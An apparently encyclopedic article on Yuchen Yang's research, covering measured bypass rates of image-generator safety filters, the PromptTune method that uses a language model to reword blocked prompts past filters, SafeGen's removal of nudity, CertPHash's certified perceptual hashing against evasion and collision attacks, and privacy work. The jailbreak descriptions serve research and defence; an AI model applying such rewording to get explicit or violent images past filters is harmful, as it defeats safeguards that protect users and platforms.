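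GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity, but its estimated rates for violence and hate were several times higher. Stable Diffusion's original filter was similarly uneven, covering sexual content but not violence. For GPT-Image-2, however, part of the difference may come from the scoring. Whether a red liquid is blood can depend on the rest of the picture, and the labellers often disagreed about such cases.

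White Circle's rates also can't be compared directly with SneakyPrompt's 57.15% on DALL·E 2, which is the share of blocked prompts for which a search eventually found a version that passed the filter. White Circle's rates are shares of all the prompts tried, including failed attempts, and a prompt counts as a success only if it produced a harmful image. The newer systems would look weaker if measured SneakyPrompt's way. Even the 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 comes to about 16 successful prompts with a budget of 1,500 images, or about 500 prompts.

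Developers who use GPT-Image-2 through OpenAI's programming interface can choose between two levels of moderation. Kharlapenko and colleagues found the lower one much more permissive. The rates in the table are for the stricter default.

Failure rates can be higher still without any such search. On a public benchmark called T2ISafety, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives a "safe rate" of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5. The benchmark has its own prompts and its own definition of "safe", and the Google rates in the table above are for a different model, Nano Banana 2, so the results don't mean that Google's systems fail more often when nobody is trying to trick them.

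OpenAI has since released a newer image system. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September, describes safeguards built on the same foundations as version 2.0's, with additions for the risks of a more capable model. White Circle's figures for GPT-Image-2 don't measure how well those additions work.

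## Yang's other research on misuse and privacy

After SneakyPrompt, Yang co-authored another attack on image generators and a method that stops a model from drawing nudity. She was the lead author of a system for recognising known illegal pictures. She has also studied the privacy of training data.

### PromptTune

*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* introduced PromptTune in March 2025. PromptTune uses a language model to reword a blocked prompt so that it avoids sensitive words but keeps its meaning. The published version of the paper came out a year later in the Findings of EACL, a language-processing conference, and lists Yang's affiliation as Penn State. The first two authors, Zhengyuan Jiang and Yuepeng Hu, are at Duke.

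The team tested three filters and two models altered by concept removal, using 100 sexual prompts from each of three sets. In the basic version of the attack, the language model rewords each prompt once and gets no feedback. For the trained version, the team had the language model reword 66,000 other prompts twice each and sent the results to the protected model. They then trained the language model to prefer rewordings that produced pictures closer to the original request. The table shows how often prompts from one set passed each filter.

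| Filter | Unaltered prompts | Basic version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 31% | 90% | 99% |
| Classifier using the prompt's embedding | 10% | 24% | 71% |
| Classifier using the image's embedding | 18% | 59% | 66% |

The text classifier is harder to fool than the keyword list because a rewording that keeps the meaning shouldn't change the prompt's embedding much. Training helped a lot against this filter, but it involves about 132,000 requests, two rewordings for each of 66,000 prompts. A company might notice that many requests, unless the attacker had their own copy of the filter to send them to.

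The team also ran SneakyPrompt against the text classifier. It got 46% of prompts through on one set and 88% on another, so the bypass rate depends on the prompts as well as the filter. Starting the search from PromptTune's rewordings raised the rates to between 96% and 98%. In a separate test, the image classifier passed all 100 bloody or violent prompts unaltered, probably because its makers built it to detect sexual content.

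A bypass rate makes no sense for concept removal, because a model that never refuses a prompt would score 100% even if none of its pictures were explicit. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* instead reports the average CLIP similarity between each picture and the original prompt. A similarity of 0.236 doesn't mean that 23.6% of attempts succeeded. It doesn't measure nudity either, since a picture of a clothed person on a sofa still matches much of a prompt about a naked one. The appendix adds a more direct measure, the average number of exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet found. These are the results for the same 100 prompts:

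| Altered model | Measure | Unaltered prompts | Basic version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Similarity | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| MACE | Exposed body parts | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| SafeGen | Similarity | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| SafeGen | Exposed body parts | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. On MACE, the basic version lowered the similarity but raised the number of exposed body parts. On SafeGen, the trained version had a higher similarity than the basic one but less than half as many exposed parts.

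Under the trained attack, the three filters let through 0.68 to 1.84 exposed parts per prompt, far more than either altered model produced. This suggests that concept removal resisted the attack better, though the comparison isn't exact because the team tested the filters on SDXL-Turbo, a newer model than the one SafeGen alters.

### SafeGen

Yang also co-authored SafeGen. The name Yuchen Yang is common, but the SafeGen paper lists the same Johns Hopkins email address for her as the first version of the PromptTune paper does.

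Earlier methods of concept removal mostly worked on the link between words and pictures, for example by weakening the model's response to "nudity". In *SafeGen*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can list every phrase with a sexual meaning. For example, the name of a pornographic actor may have an embedding far from any banned word. They therefore changed how the model handles pictures, regardless of the prompt.

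Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in an unfinished picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the results:

ε̃ = ε(*z*, *t*) + *η* (ε(*z*, *c*, *t*) − ε(*z*, *t*)).

Here *z* is the unfinished picture in embedded form, *t* the step, *c* the prompt's embedding and *η* a number, typically 7.5, that sets how strongly the prompt steers the result. The same network makes both predictions. Some of its layers, called cross-attention, bring in the prompt. Others, called self-attention, relate parts of the picture to one another and never use the prompt directly. SafeGen retrains only the self-attention layers:

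- The team took 100 sets of three images: an explicit picture, the same picture with a thick mosaic over the nudity, and an ordinary photograph of people.
- They added noise to the images and had the model remove it, with a blank prompt.
- They adjusted the layers so that the explicit picture came out as the mosaic version while the ordinary photograph came out unchanged. Keeping ordinary photographs intact had nine times the weight of producing the mosaic.

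Li and colleagues tested SafeGen on 400 adversarial prompts they generated with SneakyPrompt. They measured the nudity removal rate, which is the percentage drop in exposed body parts detected by NudeNet compared with unaltered Stable Diffusion. SafeGen removed 98.2% when the prompts used ordinary words and 98.0% when they used invented ones, while Stable Diffusion's own filter removed about 71% in both cases. SafeGen had little effect on harmless pictures. On 25,000 ordinary captions, the average similarity between caption and picture (multiplied by 100) fell from 24.56 to 24.33.

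However, the 400 prompts were ready-made, and a new search aimed at SafeGen could find more effective ones. The PromptTune team later ran such a search with SneakyPrompt, and the similarity rose from 0.224 with unaltered prompts to 0.275. But SneakyPrompt selects prompts for high similarity, and the team didn't report how much nudity those pictures contained, so it is still unclear how well SafeGen withstands an attack designed for it.

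NudeNet also makes mistakes, as White Circle's tests on DALL·E 3 showed. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, reports lower removal rates for SafeGen, about 59% to 92% depending on the test. People who run the model themselves can't simply switch SafeGen off, as they can a filter, but they can keep using the original model.

### CertPHash and the recognition of known images

Online platforms also need to find illegal pictures that people upload, above all child sexual abuse material. Many use perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short code, called a hash, so that similar images get similar hashes. The platform computes the hash of each upload and compares it with a database of hashes of known illegal images. If *f*(*x*) is the hash of image *x* and *D* is the distance between two hashes, images *x* and *y* match when

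*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is a threshold. The threshold allows for small changes, such as compression or resizing. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces 144 numbers, Facebook's PDQ 256 bits and Apple's NeuralHash 96 bits. Because the method recognises only pictures already in the database, it can't replace a safety filter on an image generator, whose pictures are new.

An attacker can exploit such a system in two ways. In an evasion attack, they make barely visible changes to an illegal image that push its hash beyond the threshold. In a collision attack, they alter one image until its hash matches another image's. This can get innocent pictures blocked or flood the system with false alarms. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a later paper, reports the first exact collisions in NeuralHash. It also reports near-collisions in PhotoDNA after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations.

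Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, trained a neural network to imitate an existing hash while resisting both attacks. The network comes with a certified guarantee, which is a mathematical proof about every possible small change to an image, whereas an ordinary test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. For evasion, the guarantee is

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + *δ*)) ≤ Δ for every change *δ* that alters no pixel value by more than *ε*.

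The proof works by following ranges of numbers through the network. In Yang and colleagues' toy example, a network multiplies its input by 2, then 3, then 4, and turns negative numbers into 0 between these steps. If the input lies between −1 and 2, the first step gives a range from −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second gives 0 to 12 and the third 0 to 48, so no allowed input can produce an output outside 0 to 48. For a hash, the system checks whether the whole final range stays within the matching threshold. The calculated range can be wider than the true one, so an image that fails the check isn't necessarily open to attack. The training keeps the ranges narrow enough for the check to succeed.

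On everyday photographs, the check succeeded for 100% of test images with *ε* = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The rate was 0.01% for a network trained on examples of attacks, which is the usual defence. Each proof covers a single image, but a platform could run the check on every picture in its database in advance. The photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the guarantee doesn't cover rotation, cropping or larger changes.

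The guarantee against collisions is much more limited. The system works backwards from a hash to the range of images that could have produced it, then checks that the ranges for different images don't overlap. This takes so much computation that Yang and colleagues could do it only for a small network and pictures of handwritten digits, where 95.41% passed at PDQ's usual threshold. The proof also covers only images within a set distance of those in the test. The paper's summary reports the 100% and the 95% together, but they come from different networks and kinds of picture.

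To test whether an attacker could cause false matches with explicit images, the team altered 6,000 harmless photographs of celebrities to match the hashes of 6,000 explicit pictures. With the strongest training, 0.04% of the attempts succeeded when pixels could change by up to 16/255, and 21.28% succeeded when they could change by up to 32/255. An attacker could still cause false alarms by making more noticeable changes.

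### What the guarantee costs

Robust training often makes a system less accurate on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that two versions of the same picture have closer hashes than two different pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 16 common alterations, such as rotation and compression, CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash.

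Much of CertPHash's lead probably comes from the team's training it on randomly altered pictures, including rotated and cropped ones, so the lead doesn't show that the guarantee improved accuracy. Comparing two versions of CertPHash on a mix of explicit and harmless pictures gives a better estimate of the guarantee's effect. In that comparison, training for changes of up to 8/255 instead of 1/255 strengthened the guarantee and lowered the average only from 0.914 to 0.911. Training on everyday photographs took about five times as long as for an ordinary network, but using the finished system takes no longer.

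In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a larger drawback in a version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ. They measured how much information each bit of the hash carries. A bit that is 0 for half of all images and 1 for the other half scores 1, while a bit that never changes scores 0. On 1,000 photographs, PDQ scored 1.00, but CertPHash scored 0.50 or 0.43, depending on its training. With less information in each hash, unrelated pictures are more likely to match by accident, which matters for a platform that checks billions of them. CertPHash also became less accurate as pictures got brighter or gained contrast.

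Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the loss of information is large enough to take seriously. It may still be consistent with the original results, because Yang's team had certified the PDQ version only on handwritten digits and used PhotoDNA's hashes for photographs. Jiang and colleagues also found that attacks flipped about as many bits in CertPHash as in PDQ. This alone doesn't break the guarantee, because two PDQ hashes can differ in 90 of their 256 bits and still match.

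### Privacy and other work

Yang's work on privacy began with attacks. The 2021 paper *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* appeared at NDSS, a security conference. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which can cause harm when membership is sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis.

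She then worked on defences, according to a bibliography of her papers, *Yuchen Yang*. PrivateFL, presented at USENIX Security in 2023, concerns federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without handing over their data. The model can still reveal something about the data, so PrivateFL adds differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit the influence of any one record. In its standard form, a training method *A* is differentially private if, for any two data sets *X* and *X*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

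P(*A*(*X*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* · P(*A*(*X*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*.

In this formula, *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that set the strength of the protection. If both are close to 0, the model is almost the same with or without a given person's record, and membership inference is little better than guessing. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, so PrivateFL applies a separate transformation to each participant's data to recover some of that accuracy.

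A 2024 paper, *Pseudo-Probability Unlearning*, is about removing the influence of particular records from a model already trained on them. The obvious way is to retrain the model without those records, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Membership inference is a natural test of any faster method, because if an attacker can still tell that a record was in the training data, its influence hasn't been fully removed.

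Yang also led *Follow the Rules*, a 2024 paper at the computer-vision conference ECCV that uses language models to reason about unusual events in video. Penn State's list of her publications also includes papers on medical imaging and speech, but some of these may be by other researchers with the same name.
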